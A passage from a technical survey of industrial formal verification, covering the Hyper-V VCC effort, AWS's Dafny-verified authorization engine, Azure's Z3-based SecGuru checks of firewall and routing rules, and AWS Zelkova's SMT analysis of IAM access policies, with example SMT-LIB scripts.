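Some properties need ghost code, which is used only for verification. For instance, VCC uses first-order logic, which cannot express that one record is reachable from another through a chain of pointers of any length. Engineers could instead add a ghost field containing the set of reachable records, and ghost code to update it whenever the real structure changes. VCC does not allow ghost code to affect the real program.

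Hyper-V runs on several processors at once, so one thread can change data while another is using it. VCC allows a thread to make ordinary writes only to data it owns. Threads may access shared data only in marked atomic blocks, each containing at most one real read or write. At the start of each block, VCC discards every fact it had established about the shared data except those the invariants guarantee. It can then check each function as if a single thread were running, without examining every order in which the threads might act.

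Cohen and colleagues report that the hypervisor team restarted its annotations in November 2008 after changing its method. By June 2009, it had added about 13,500 lines of annotations and verified about 350 functions, or roughly 20% of the hypervisor's code. Fourteen engineers verified an average of two functions a day, which suggests about seven person-days per function, including time spent on invariants for about 150 data structures or groups of structures. At that pace, the remaining 80% would have taken more than two further years.

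The engineers spent much of their time on failed proofs. A proof could fail because of an error in the code, an error in the annotations or a formula that Z3 could not solve in time. VCC took about 25 seconds on average to verify a function, but one successful proof initially took about 50,000 seconds, or nearly 14 hours. Changes to the method and the tools reduced this to less than 1,000 seconds. The researchers found that productivity began to suffer when a check took more than a minute, and that functions taking an hour or more were essentially intractable. They built several tools to help, including one that detects cycles of triggers that set each other off.

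The team did not complete the proof. *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification*, by Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz, reports that the team had verified "crucial and tricky portions" of the hypervisor when the project ended in 2010. An extension of VCC had also verified 14,000 lines of macro assembly code. But the researchers were still far from having a theory, even on paper, that would connect these results to a correct running system.

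One gap was that VCC assumed a working call stack and memory map, which the hypervisor itself had to set up. Another was that processors delay some writes to memory, so those writes may reach other processors in a different order from the one VCC assumed. The researchers had also not proved that VCC was sound. The project showed that engineers could verify difficult parts of a commercial system, but it did not produce a verified hypervisor.

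### The AWS authorization engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) chose a much smaller target, its authorization engine, which decides whether to allow each request to a customer's data based on policies the customer has written. More than 200 services together call the engine over a billion times per second. The old engine, written in Java, was about ten years old, and AWS found it increasingly hard to be confident that a change would not alter decisions for existing customers.

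*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS built a replacement for its authorization engine over four years. The team first considered verifying the existing Java code, but the available tools struggled with its exceptions and mutable data. They therefore wrote a new engine in Dafny and translated it into Java.

The top level of the specification is short:

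```
if a policy forbids the request:        explicit deny
otherwise, if a policy permits it:      allow
otherwise:                              implicit deny
```

The team proved 52 properties of the full specification, including that a single matching "deny" always overrides any "allow". These proofs concern the engine's rules; AWS uses solvers separately to analyze customers' own policies.

The specification did not have to be fast. For example, policies can contain patterns such as `photo-*.jpg`, in which the star matches any sequence of characters. At each star, the specification tries both ending the match there and matching one more character before continuing. This method is easy to understand, but its running time can grow exponentially. The production version uses a loop whose running time grows only with the square of the input length. A postcondition requires it to return the same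 result as the specification for every pattern and text. The production method has 220 lines of Dafny, 111 of which are ghost code for the proof.

The project contains 2,751 lines of Dafny implementation, 11,570 lines of specification and proof, and 1,557 lines that describe the Java libraries the engine uses. Dafny takes these library descriptions as axioms, so an error in one could invalidate a proof. The implementation compiles to 3,303 lines of Java. AWS wrote its own compiler because the standard one produced Java that was slow and hard to read. The new compiler's output was readable enough that engineers who knew the old engine but not Dafny could review the new engine.

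### Testing the specification against the old engine

The proofs could not show that the specification matched the old engine, so AWS tested this separately. Early tests on generated policies and requests revealed 13 differences, which the team corrected. Throughout 2023, AWS ran the new engine alongside the old one in production. The old engine still made the decisions while AWS compared the results, at first for 0.1% of requests and eventually for all of them.

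The shadow tests exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification. For instance, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, assuming that such small differences would not matter in a worldwide system, but in some cases the milliseconds changed the decision. The tests found no errors in the proofs or the tools.

After eight versions, the two engines agreed on 10¹⁵ production requests, about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests per second. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024. It kept the old one running as a shadow for another month, found no differences and turned it off.

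The new engine reached decisions about three times as fast, cutting average latency by 65% across all services. On four busy services, the latency threshold for the slowest 1% of decisions fell by 83%. A careful rewrite without proofs might have achieved some of this speedup, but Chakarov and colleagues argue that the proofs made it safer to optimise the code. They never saw an optimisation cause a wrong decision during the shadow tests.

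### F* in cryptography and parsing

F*, another language designed for proofs, also uses Z3. Programmers can write low-level code in a subset called Low*, which a compiler translates into C. EverCrypt, a library of cryptographic functions written this way, is part of Firefox and the Linux kernel, according to Chakarov and colleagues. They also list EverParse, which produces verified parsers for binary data, among the verified software that industry has adopted. A verified parser can rule out the buffer overflows that SAGE is used to find, in the code that the proof covers.

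Cryptographic functions have an advantage over the AWS engine as targets for proof because a published standard usually defines what they must compute. AWS had to reconstruct its specification from an old program and its documentation.

### The cost of proof

A common objection to deductive verification is that the proof takes far more work than the program. Chakarov and colleagues compare the AWS engine with two earlier systems. Ironclad Apps is a set of secure server programs that Microsoft Research verified with Dafny. seL4 is an operating system kernel verified in Isabelle, a proof assistant in which people guide much of the proof by hand. The table adds an estimate for Hyper-V:

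| Project | Main tool | Lines of specification and proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-V, as of June 2009 | VCC | about 0.7 |
| AWS authorization engine | Dafny | about 5 |
| Ironclad Apps | Dafny | about 5 |
| seL4, first version | Isabelle | about 20 |

The Hyper-V estimate divides 13,500 lines of annotations by 20,000 lines of code, which were 20% of the C code. The estimate is rough because some annotations belonged to functions the team had not yet verified, and the team may not yet have done the harder proofs. For the AWS engine, the line counts give a ratio of 4.2, or 4.8 including the library descriptions.

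The ratios suggest that solvers can save a lot of proof writing compared with an interactive tool such as Isabelle. They are weak evidence of how much, because the teams verified different systems and proved different properties. The work can also be slow even when the ratio is low. With VCC, the engineers wrote less than one line of annotation per line of code but still spent about a week on each function.

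Writing proofs was also only part of the work at AWS. The team spent a third of its effort on writing the specification, proofs and implementation, a third on building the compiler, and a third on testing, so the proofs took less than a third of the total. A rewrite without proofs would also have needed much of the testing, but not the special compiler. Finished proofs can also fail after unrelated changes, which delayed some deployments by up to 14 days.

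The shortage of experts is a harder objection to answer. The Hyper-V project involved up to 20 people for three years. The AWS paper has 38 authors, including Leino, the creator of Dafny, though they may not all have worked on the engine full-time. In a talk on the project, *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, AWS acknowledged that many developers working on the surrounding code were unfamiliar with formal methods. They can review and debug the engine because its Java code is readable, but someone who knows Dafny still has to update the proofs when the engine changes. Few companies could assemble such a team, which is one reason for the current interest in having language models write invariants and proofs.

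The two industrial cases support using full proofs for small programs that a company runs constantly and must get right. AWS finished a proof of fewer than 3,000 lines of code, while the Hyper-V team did not finish one of about 100,000. Besides the larger size, the Hyper-V team had to deal with existing C code, several processors and the details of the hardware.

AWS used a less laborious method for Cedar, a newer authorization language. Its developers wrote a specification in Lean and proved important properties of it, then wrote the production version by hand in Rust. They test the two versions against each other on random inputs rather than proving that they always agree, so some differences may go undetected.

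## Firewall and routing rules in Microsoft Azure

A firewall's rule list is far easier to verify than a hypervisor. It works like a small program that takes a packet of network data and either allows or blocks it. The list has no loops, so nobody has to write an invariant, and no pointers, so the formula needs no quantified axioms about memory. Microsoft has used Z3 to check such lists in its Azure cloud since 2013, according to *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019).

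Azure's customers share machines and networks but do not trust one another. Access-control lists (ACLs), which are lists of rules on routers, firewalls and hypervisors, keep their traffic apart. A wrong rule can cut off several services at once or expose a management system to attackers. Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues report in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (2016) that some lists had a few thousand rules. The policies behind them seldom changed, but the lists needed constant editing because addresses changed whenever Azure added machines. The team built a tool called SecGuru to check the lists.

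### From a rule list to a formula

A packet's header contains source and destination addresses, which are 32 bits each in version 4 of the Internet Protocol. It also contains a protocol number and two 16-bit port numbers, which identify services on the machines. SecGuru represents all of these as bit-vectors. A rule gives a range for each field and an action. In the address range 171.64.64.0/20, for example, the first 20 bits are fixed and the other 12 can vary, so it covers the 4,096 addresses from 171.64.64.0 to 171.64.79.255. The formula for this range is two comparisons between unsigned numbers.

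Routers apply the first rule that matches and deny the packet if none does. Jayaraman and colleagues build the formula from the top of the list down. Let r(i) be the condition for rule i, and P(i) the condition for a packet that reaches rule i to get through:

```
rule i permits:        P(i) = r(i) or P(i+1)
rule i denies:         P(i) = (not r(i)) and P(i+1)
after the last rule:   P = false
```

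This is equivalent to a nested if-then-else. Azure's hypervisors use another convention, in which rule order doesn't matter. A packet passes if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "deny" rule does. In both cases, the formula grows only in proportion to the number of rules.

Here is a three-rule list for a router that applies the first match:

```
1  permit   destination 171.64.64.0/20    any port
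2  deny     any destination               port 445
3  permit   destination 171.64.0.0/15     any port
```

Rule 2 blocks port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing, but rule 1 exempts 4,096 addresses from the block. Suppose an engineer notices that the range in rule 3 contains the range in rule 1, and deletes rule 1 as redundant. This script asks Z3 for a packet that the two lists treat differently:

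```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const dst (_ BitVec 32))
(declare-const port (_ BitVec 16))
(define-fun in20 () Bool
  (and (bvule #xab404000 dst) (bvule dst #xab404fff)))
(define-fun in15 () Bool
  (and (bvule #xab400000 dst) (bvule dst #xab41ffff)))
(define-fun p445 () Bool (= port #x01bd))
(define-fun before () Bool
  (ite in20 true (ite p445 false (ite in15 true false))))
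(define-fun after () Bool
  (ite p445 false (ite in15 true false)))
(assert (distinct before after))
(check-sat)
; sat
(get-value (dst port))
; for example ((dst #xab404000) (port #x01bd))
```

`bvule` means "less than or equal to" for unsigned bit-vectors. The script omits the source address and the protocol because none of the rules uses them. The packet in the last comment is addressed to 171.64.64.0 on port 445. The old list permits it under rule 1, but the new list denies it.

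A correct rewrite could consist of three "permit" rules, one for the smaller range on any port and two for the larger range on ports 0 to 444 and 446 to 65,535. Z3 would return unsat, which proves that the lists agree on all 2⁴⁸ combinations of address and port.

### Listing every difference

An engineer cannot tell from one packet how much traffic a change affects, so SecGuru starts from the packet that Z3 returns and widens each field in turn. To extend the address range downwards, it queries Z3 for a lower address at which the two lists agree for some packet in the current range. If there is one, SecGuru repeats the query to find the highest such address and stops just above it. In the example, the address widens to the full 171.64.64.0/20 range, but the port cannot be widened beyond 445. SecGuru records this block of packets, excludes it and searches for another difference. There is none,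 so the report has a single line that looks much like a firewall rule.

A block can also have several separate ranges in each field, which makes some reports much shorter. A difference with two ranges in each of N fields fits in one such block, but it would take 2ᴺ blocks with only one range per field.

Jayaraman and colleagues measured both kinds of query on a dual-core computer with 4 GB of memory:

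| Lists | Check one required property | List all differences |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's own, 200 to 1,000 rules | 0.3 seconds | 1.5 to 3 seconds |
| Artificial, 1,000 rules | 0.3 to 0.8 seconds | 78 to 100 seconds |
| Artificial, 15,000 rules | 1.8 to 38 seconds | 28 to 59 minutes |

The artificial pairs had no permitted traffic in common, which is the worst case for listing differences. Real comparisons are usually between two versions of the same list.

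### Why Z3 need not try every packet

Andrew Helwer, a software engineer at Azure, used Z3 to replace the firewall rules on Azure's computers. Microsoft Research reports that Z3 took less than a second to guarantee that the new firewalls were as secure and available as the old ones. Helwer writes in *Checking Firewall Equivalence with Z3* (2018) that the old rules were a confusing mix of overlapping "allow" and "block" lists, which his team wanted to replace with a simple "allow" list. He estimates that testing all 2⁸⁰ possible packets at a billion per second would take 38 million years, whereas Z3 handles firewalls with 300 rules in a fraction of a second.

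Helwer's arithmetic is right, but the comparison is with the slowest possible method. A rule list treats all packets between two neighbouring range limits alike. In the example above, the limits divide the addresses into five intervals and the ports into three, so testing one packet from each of the 15 combinations would be enough. Long lists can have too many combinations for this shortcut to work. If 300 rules each set a range for the source and destination addresses and ports, there can be about 130 billion.

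Z3 can rule out many combinations at once. If it assumes that the port is not 445, for instance, the two lists agree whatever the address is, so it can learn a clause that excludes all those packets. The formulas also contain only comparisons with constants, which avoids the bit-vector arithmetic that slowed some of the driver checks. Every field has a fixed width, unlike the text patterns in the access policies that Amazon Web Services checks.

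Specialised algorithms for comparing firewalls also avoid enumeration. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 could be much slower than these algorithms in the worst case. They chose Z3 because one solver could handle every convention for combining rules, as well as details such as the flags that mark a packet as part of an existing connection.

### SecGuru in production

Engineers write "contracts" that describe what a rule list must do. One contract requires that customers' machines cannot reach the remote-login ports of management devices. SecGuru fills in the current addresses for each datacenter and uses Z3 to search for a packet that violates the contract. Engineers check changes against the same contracts before deploying them.

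In *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure*, Bjørner and Jayaraman (2016) report that SecGuru checked the lists once a day and after every router update. It ran more than 40,000 checks a month, each taking 150 to 600 milliseconds, so a single processor could do a month's checks in less than seven hours. While Azure was building out its datacenters, SecGuru raised about one alert a day. A typical alert identified three to five faulty address ranges, or about 16,000 addresses. Many deviations arose when administrators changed settings to debug a live problem.

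Jayaraman and colleagues say in one passage that SecGuru covers thousands of routers and firewalls, and in another that it covers hundreds. Bjørner and Jayaraman write that every alert was "directly actionable", in contrast to the false alarms common in program analysis. Neither paper reports the number of false alarms or compares outages before and after SecGuru was introduced, so the evidence that it prevented outages is the engineers' own experience.

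The most detailed case is an old list that controlled traffic between Azure and the Internet. Manual edits had expanded it to more than 3,000 rules, and updates often caused outages. The team wrote contracts for the connections it understood and treated everything else as "don't care". It then simplified the list in steps, checking the contracts before each change and adding new ones afterwards. The final list had fewer than 1,000 rules, and the work caused no major outage. The contracts did not protect the "don't care" traffic, so SecGuru would not have flagged a change that blocked an undocumented connection.

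### Local contracts for routing

Firewalls allow or block packets, and routing tables determine where packets go next. Each entry in a routing table maps a range of destination addresses to one or more neighbouring routers. If several ranges contain a packet's destination address, the router uses the narrowest. SecGuru can therefore encode the table as another nested choice that checks the narrowest ranges first.

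Whether a packet arrives depends on every router along its path. A direct check would combine all the tables into one formula, which would require a consistent snapshot of a network that is always changing. Microsoft avoided this by using the regular design of its datacenters, where each router has a fixed role in a hierarchy. A simplified version with three layers might have these contracts:

```
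rack router:      addresses in its rack      -> the machine itself
                  all other addresses        -> the layer above
cluster router:   addresses in its cluster   -> the right rack router
                  all other addresses        -> the layer above
top router:       every address              -> the right cluster
```

If every router satisfies its contract, a packet for another cluster reaches it by going up two layers and down two. The packet cannot loop, because no router sends it up again once it has started down. This argument about the design replaces the global query, so Z3 only has to check each table against its own contract, and the checks can run in parallel.

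If a cluster router mistakenly sends packets for some of its own cluster's addresses up to the top router, the top router will send them back down, and the packets could loop between the two. Z3 can detect the error from the cluster router's table alone and return one of the affected addresses.

Local checks also reveal faults that have not yet caused trouble. Azure has several routers for most jobs, and Bjørner and Jayaraman point out that all but one in a group could be misconfigured without anyone noticing until the last one failed. One of their contracts requires routers at the same level of a cluster to treat the cluster's addresses identically. Others cover the messages in which routers announce the addresses they can reach. For example, a router must reject an announcement for addresses outside the permitted range so that another network cannot impersonate them.

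At the time of Bjørner and Jayaraman's paper, SecGuru checked about 500 gigabytes of routing tables a day. Microsoft later did this work with a tool called the Reality Checker for Data Centers (RCDC). According to Microsoft Research, the routing checks grew to cover hundreds of thousands of routers and trillions of network paths, and took minutes. The checks found configuration mistakes, software bugs, faulty hardware and errors that engineers introduced while handling incidents.

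### What the local checks miss

Using local contracts to reason about the whole network depends on the datacenter's design. Bjørner and Jayaraman warn that their contracts do not carry over to arbitrary networks. In a network that had grown without a plan, packets could loop even if each router did what its administrator intended.

The contracts also depend on accurate records of which routers exist, how they are connected and which addresses belong where. If a record assigns an address range to the wrong cluster, a table with the same mistake will pass the check. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues found that incorrect inputs to the control system were a leading cause of major outages at a large network operator. They did not study Azure's checkers, but their finding suggests that errors in such records deserve as much attention as errors in the tables.

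A router with a correct routing table can still drop packets because of a damaged cable or an overloaded link. Firewall rules may also block traffic that the routing tables would deliver. SecGuru checks both kinds of configuration, but *Reachability analysis for AWS based networks* notes that SecGuru does not analyze reachability across the full network.

Another limitation is that a check on the live network finds an error only after the change that caused it has taken effect. Routers compute their tables from their settings and their neighbours' announcements, so the table that a planned change will produce does not exist until the change is made.

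*The only constant in life is change* (Tantsura, 2022) describes how Azure dealt with this. An engineer specifies a change, and the system applies it to an emulated copy of the network that runs the same software as the real devices. Z3 then checks the result and reports a pass or a failure. A faster simulator can predict the tables for an entire Azure region within minutes, and Azure compares these predictions with the real tables every day. Azure also had a tool called Spock for testing reachability across the network. It used older model-checking algorithms, so Z3 was no longer the only engine used for such tests.

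In the same talk, from June 2022, Tantsura reported continuous checks on more than 100,000 devices. An undated Microsoft page about Bjørner's work, which mentions events of 2021, reports over 5 billion Z3 queries a day for SecGuru and RCDC, or about 58,000 per second. These figures are strong evidence of routine use in the early 2020s, but they do not show whether Azure still runs the same tools in 2026.

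## Access policies at Amazon Web Services

The access policies of Amazon Web Services (AWS) mostly compare text, which can be of any length, whereas firewall rules compare numbers of fixed width. Customers write these policies, and one access-control error exposed the records of more than two million customers of the publisher Dow Jones. The authorization engine that AWS rewrote in Dafny applies the policies to one request at a time. A separate tool, Zelkova, translates a policy into a formula and uses SMT solvers to check all possible requests at once.

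### Allow and deny statements

A policy is a list of statements in the language of AWS's Identity and Access Management service (IAM). As Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, each statement allows or denies access and specifies a principal (who is making the request), an action such as reading a file, and a resource such as the file itself. It can also set conditions, for example on the network that the request comes from. A statement can use a star as a wildcard for any number of characters and a question mark for exactly one.

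AWS grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. The firewall rules on Azure's hypervisors combine in the same way.

Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a university course. The files are in a bucket, a container in Amazon's storage service S3:

```
Policy X
  allow   students               read   cs240/Exam.pdf
  allow   teaching assistants    read   cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf

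Policy Y
  allow   everyone               read   cs240/*
  deny    students               read   cs240/Answer.pdf
```

Each statement becomes a condition on the principal, the action and the resource. The formula for a whole policy is:

```
(allow1 or allow2 or ...)  and  not (deny1 or deny2 or ...)
```

Zelkova's basic operation checks whether one policy is at most as permissive as another. To compare X with Y, it gives the solver the formula "X and not Y", which describes a request that X allows and Y does not. Here the formula is unsatisfiable, so Y allows everything that X does. The reverse formula, "Y and not X", is satisfied by a student reading `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`, for example, so Y is strictly more permissive.

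The same operation can check a security rule, because an engineer can write the rule as a policy. Suppose the university wants people to read its files only from its own network. The engineer writes a boundary policy that allows reading only from that network and every other action from anywhere. If the course's policy is at most as permissive as the boundary, the rule holds. Otherwise, the counterexample is an attempt to read a file from outside the network.

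### Wildcards and the theory of strings

The formulas need a theory of strings, which covers operations on text such as joining two pieces or checking how a piece begins. Zelkova can translate simple wildcard patterns into a few of these operations:

```
cs2*/Exam*     starts with "cs2"  and  contains "/Exam"
ab*bc          starts with "ab"   and  ends with "bc"   and  is not "abc"
```

The second pattern needs the extra condition because it requires at least four letters, but "abc" also starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", using the same "b" for both.

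This translation works for up to two stars. For `a*b*c*d`, it would check that the text contains a "b" and a "c" but not that the "b" comes first, so it would wrongly accept "acbd". Zelkova translates patterns with three or more stars, and any pattern with a question mark, into regular expressions, a standard notation for sets of texts. The solver can check whether a text belongs to such a set.

Wildcards can make a query very hard. For example, `*a?????????` matches any text whose tenth character from the end is an "a". A program reading the text from left to right cannot detect the end in advance, so it has to track which of the last ten characters were an "a". There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, and each further question mark doubles that number, so 29 question marks give about a billion.

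A query may require a text that matches several such patterns and avoids others, so the search has to track all the patterns together. This takes little memory, because the search stores only its current position in each pattern, but the number of steps may grow exponentially. Backes and colleagues state that the wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Most researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as those about bit-vectors without quantifiers.

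Real policies are usually much easier to analyze. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected policy questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read and translate the policies.

### Several solvers for one query

General-purpose solvers still failed on some short queries. Backes and colleagues asked whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because the star after the "a" in the second pattern can match the extra "b", but neither Z3 nor CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, could solve the query. Their string solvers also handle equations between unknown texts, a harder problem that does not arise in access policies.

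AWS therefore built Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that turns each regular expression into an automaton. An automaton reads text one character at a time and moves between a finite number of states. This method can in principle decide every query about regular expressions, although the automaton may be enormous.

Zelkova sends each query to all its solvers at once and takes the first answer, an arrangement called a solver portfolio. Backes and colleagues counted how often each solver finished first:

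| Solver | One million unsat queries | One million sat queries |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 965,092 | 959,543 |
| CVC4 | 34,908 | 39,932 |
| Z3Automata | 0 | 525 |

When a query was unsatisfiable, the cause was always a simple part of the formula, such as two different values for the same field, which the general solvers detected quickly. When a query was satisfiable, the solver also had to satisfy the difficult patterns. Z3Automata was the fastest on only about one in 1,900 satisfiable queries, but the other solvers would often never have finished those. At ten million satisfiable queries a day, one in 1,900 would be more than 5,000.

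By 2022, the portfolio contained CVC4, cvc5 and two solvers based on Z3 (the ordinary string solver and the automata version). AWS had intended cvc5 to replace CVC4 but kept both because cvc5 was slower on some queries.

### What counts as public

Policy Y for the university course contains a mistake that is easy to overlook. "Everyone" includes the whole internet, not just everyone on the course. This script searches for a request that the policy grants to an outsider:

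```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-const who String)
(declare-const action String)
(declare-const file String)
(define-fun allow () Bool
  (and (= action "read") (str.prefixof "cs240/" file)))
(define-fun deny () Bool
  (and (= action "read") (= who "students")
       (= file "cs240/Answer.pdf")))
(assert (and allow (not deny)))
(assert (not (or (= who "students") (= who "assistants"))))
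(check-sat)
; sat
(get-value (who file))
; for example ((who "visitor") (file "cs240/Answer.pdf"))
```

`str.prefixof` tests whether the second text begins with the first. Z3's model describes a visitor reading the exam answers. Everyone except students can read them. If the "allow" statement covered only students and assistants, Z3 would return `unsat`.

AWS describes a similar mistake by a customer who wants to keep one principal out of a bucket. The customer writes a statement that allows every principal except that one, which opens the bucket to the rest of the world. The correct statement would have been a "deny" for that one principal.

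The script names the people the university trusts, but AWS wanted a definition of "public" that would work for every bucket without further information from the customer. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues explain in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (2024) that Zelkova treats the accounts, networks and users named in a policy as trusted. It removes the parts of the policy that give access only to them. If the remainder still allows any request, the policy is public.

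Internet addresses need a different rule because one company may own millions of them, while a long list of address ranges could cover the entire internet. After talking to customers, AWS chose to treat a policy as public if it allows more than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses, the size of the largest block that a single organisation owns.

SMT solvers find one solution and do not normally count them, so D’Antoni and colleagues sort the addresses into groups that the policy treats alike. In one of their examples, a policy allows Alice to connect from 14.0.0.0/7 and Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, but it denies all requests from 14.0.0.0/8. This gives three groups:

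```
14.0.0.0/8      16,777,216 addresses     denied
15.0.0.0/8      16,777,216 addresses     allowed for Alice
20.0.0.0/7      33,554,432 addresses     allowed for Bob
```

A single query tests one address from each group, adds up the sizes of the groups that the policy allows, and compares the total with the limit. Here the total is about 50 million, so the policy is public. One solver in the portfolio could not combine strings with addition, so the researchers also wrote a version without arithmetic, which uses a list, made beforehand, of the combinations of groups that exceed the limit. Bob's group exceeds it alone, and the other two exceed it together. The method took less than three seconds on 99.999% of 700,000 policies containing internet addresses.

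### Blocking public access, and what happens on a timeout

Amazon uses this definition in S3 Block Public Access. According to All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, the feature prevents customers from giving a bucket a public policy. If a bucket already has one, the feature blocks access from outside the owner's account.

Bouchet, Cook and colleagues explain in *Block Public Access* (2020) that calling a solver for every check would have been too slow for a service that receives millions of requests per second. Removing the trusted parts of a policy usually leaves so little that a simple inspection of the text can show that the policy is not public. The solvers check only the policies that this inspection cannot settle.

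As of 2022, Zelkova stopped a solver after 30 seconds. If no solver has determined by then whether the policy is public, S3 Block Public Access treats it as public, because assuming otherwise could leave private data open to anyone.

Under this default, a bucket whose policy has not changed can become "public" because a query that used to finish now times out. The feature then blocks access from outside the owner's account, including by people the owner meant to admit. Some internet-connected devices depend on the same checks, so a timeout could stop a smart lock from letting someone into their home. Unlike SAGE, which could try another path, AWS has to decide on every policy.

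### Findings in place of specifications

Some companies wrote their own security rules for a solver to check. The investment firm Bridgewater Associates used Zelkova to check that its policies did not let anyone take data out of the company. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a checker that the software company Stedi built on Z3. The checker provides evidence that Stedi's staff cannot access customers' data. Most AWS customers, however, had neither the time nor the training to write formal rules.

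One solution was for AWS to write the questions. *Neha Rungta's 2022 CAV keynote*, from Amazon Science, explains that AWS services send standard queries to Zelkova on behalf of customers, such as whether a bucket's policy grants public access. This resembles Microsoft's approach to drivers, which all had to obey the same rules. But no standard rule can determine whether a particular supplier should have access to a particular bucket, because that depends on what the customer intended.

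IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, reports who outside a customer's "zone of trust" has access to the customer's resources. The customer chooses the zone, which is either one account or a whole organisation, and does not need to write a specification. The tool lists each case of outside access as a "finding". The customer archives the findings that describe intended access and edits the policy to remove unintended access.

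The list has to be complete, specific and short. A list of every permitted request would be complete and specific, but it could be far too long, because AWS account numbers alone have 10¹² possible values. The single entry "Everybody has access" would be short and cover every case, but it would be a false alarm for nearly every policy.

Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, explain how the tool produces the list. Their example has two networks, A and B, and two organisations, 1 and 2:

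```
allow   requests from network A or network B
allow   requests from organisation 2
deny    requests from network B, unless they come from organisation 1
```

The tool collects the values that the policy mentions and treats all other values of the same field alike. This method, which SLAM also applied to drivers, is called predicate abstraction. Here it reduces the possible requests to nine combinations, and one Zelkova query for each shows whether the policy allows it:

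| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Network B | allowed | denied | denied |
| Any other network | denied | allowed | denied |

The tool doesn't need five findings to report the five allowed combinations. The whole first row is allowed, so "network A" would be enough to describe it. With more fields, the number of combinations would also grow very quickly.

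Stratified predicate abstraction starts with the broadest possible finding and narrows it only when necessary. It keeps a finding if the policy allows some request that the finding covers but no narrower finding does:

```
1  anyone              other network, other organisation?    denied:  narrow it
2  network A           network A, other organisation?        allowed: keep
   network B           network B, other organisation?        denied:  narrow it
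   organisation 1      other network, organisation 1?        denied:  narrow it
   organisation 2      other network, organisation 2?        allowed: keep
3  network B and
   organisation 1      network B, organisation 1?            allowed: keep
```

At the third level, the tool skips every combination that "network A" or "organisation 2" already covers, which leaves only one to check. It therefore needs six queries instead of nine. The result is three findings:

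- requests from network A have access;
- requests from organisation 2 have access;
- requests from network B have access if they come from organisation 1.

The findings together cover every request that the policy allows, so a reviewer who is satisfied with each one can accept the whole policy without working out how its statements interact.

The finding about organisation 2 is slightly too broad because it includes organisation 2's requests from network B, which the policy denies. An exact finding would be "organisation 2, except from network B". AWS accepted this imprecision because it considered findings with exceptions harder for customers to judge. The error can cause unnecessary concern, but it cannot hide access the policy grants.

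Backes and colleagues tested the algorithm on policies customers were using. They selected 1,387 at random and kept the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. For 64% of these, the tool reported at most a fifth of the possible findings, and for 85% at most half. It took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on every policy except one, which took about 2.3 seconds.

These results show that the lists are much shorter than a full table, but half of a large table can still be long. The experiment also did not test whether people judge the findings correctly. If a customer archives a dangerous finding by mistake, the solver's correct answer no longer protects them.

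### A billion solver calls a day

AWS made about a thousand solver calls a day when it began this work and a billion a day by 2022, five years later. Much of the growth came from automation. Customers can turn on IAM Access Analyzer with one click, and it then checks their policies at regular intervals and whenever they change. Even the small policy above needs six queries per check.

The figure is strong evidence that SMT solvers can run reliably as part of a large commercial service. It does not measure how many questions customers ask, how many policies they have, or how many mistakes the tool has caught.

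A billion solver calls a day is about 11,600 per second, far fewer than the ordinary requests to the access service, which involve no solver. IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* reports 1.2 billion of those requests per second in 2025.

### Policies that work together

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but several policies can affect the same request. User policies define what each user may do, resource policies define who may use each resource, and organisations can set limits on both. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why analysing these policies separately is not enough.

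In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read a bucket in account 222. (A role is an identity that people or programs can take on to do a job.) Access across accounts requires permission from both sides. The bucket's owner can give it to account 111 as a whole, and the administrator of that account can then pass it on to Ace:

| Ace's own policy | The bucket's policy | Decision |
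|---|---|---|
| None | Allows account 111 | Denied |
| Allows reading the bucket | None | Denied |
| Allows reading the bucket | Allows account 111 | Allowed |

Suppose Zelkova checks each policy separately for a request from Ace. In the last two rows, it finds that Ace's policy allows the request and the bucket's policy does not, since the bucket's policy never mentions Ace. Both rows give the same pair of results, but the correct decisions differ, so no rule for combining the results could be right in both cases.

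Barnett and colleagues solve this by evaluating the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111. If no statement denies the request, the condition for access is:

```
Ace's policy allows Ace   and
(the bucket's policy allows Ace   or   the bucket's policy allows account 111)
```

They used a small language, whose structure follows the production engine's code, to write such rules for every kind of policy. A translator then turns the rules into one formula, using Zelkova for the individual policies.

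The team tested the model on about 1,500 cases covering the ways different types of policy can allow or deny a request. They compared it with the production engine and with a simple program that followed AWS's public documentation. The model and the engine agreed on every case. The documentation was incomplete for two of them, so AWS corrected it.

These tests checked only how the engine combines policies. The team relied on years of experience with Zelkova for the wording of individual statements. The model and the engine agreed on 1,500 cases, which is good evidence that they always agree but does not prove it.

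The new tool took a median of 182 milliseconds per request and answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds. Teams at Amazon send it about two million requests a week. One use is to find everyone who can access highly sensitive data, such as health and payment records. Another is to check whether a proposed change to an organisation's limits would permit access that it shouldn't or remove access that is necessary.

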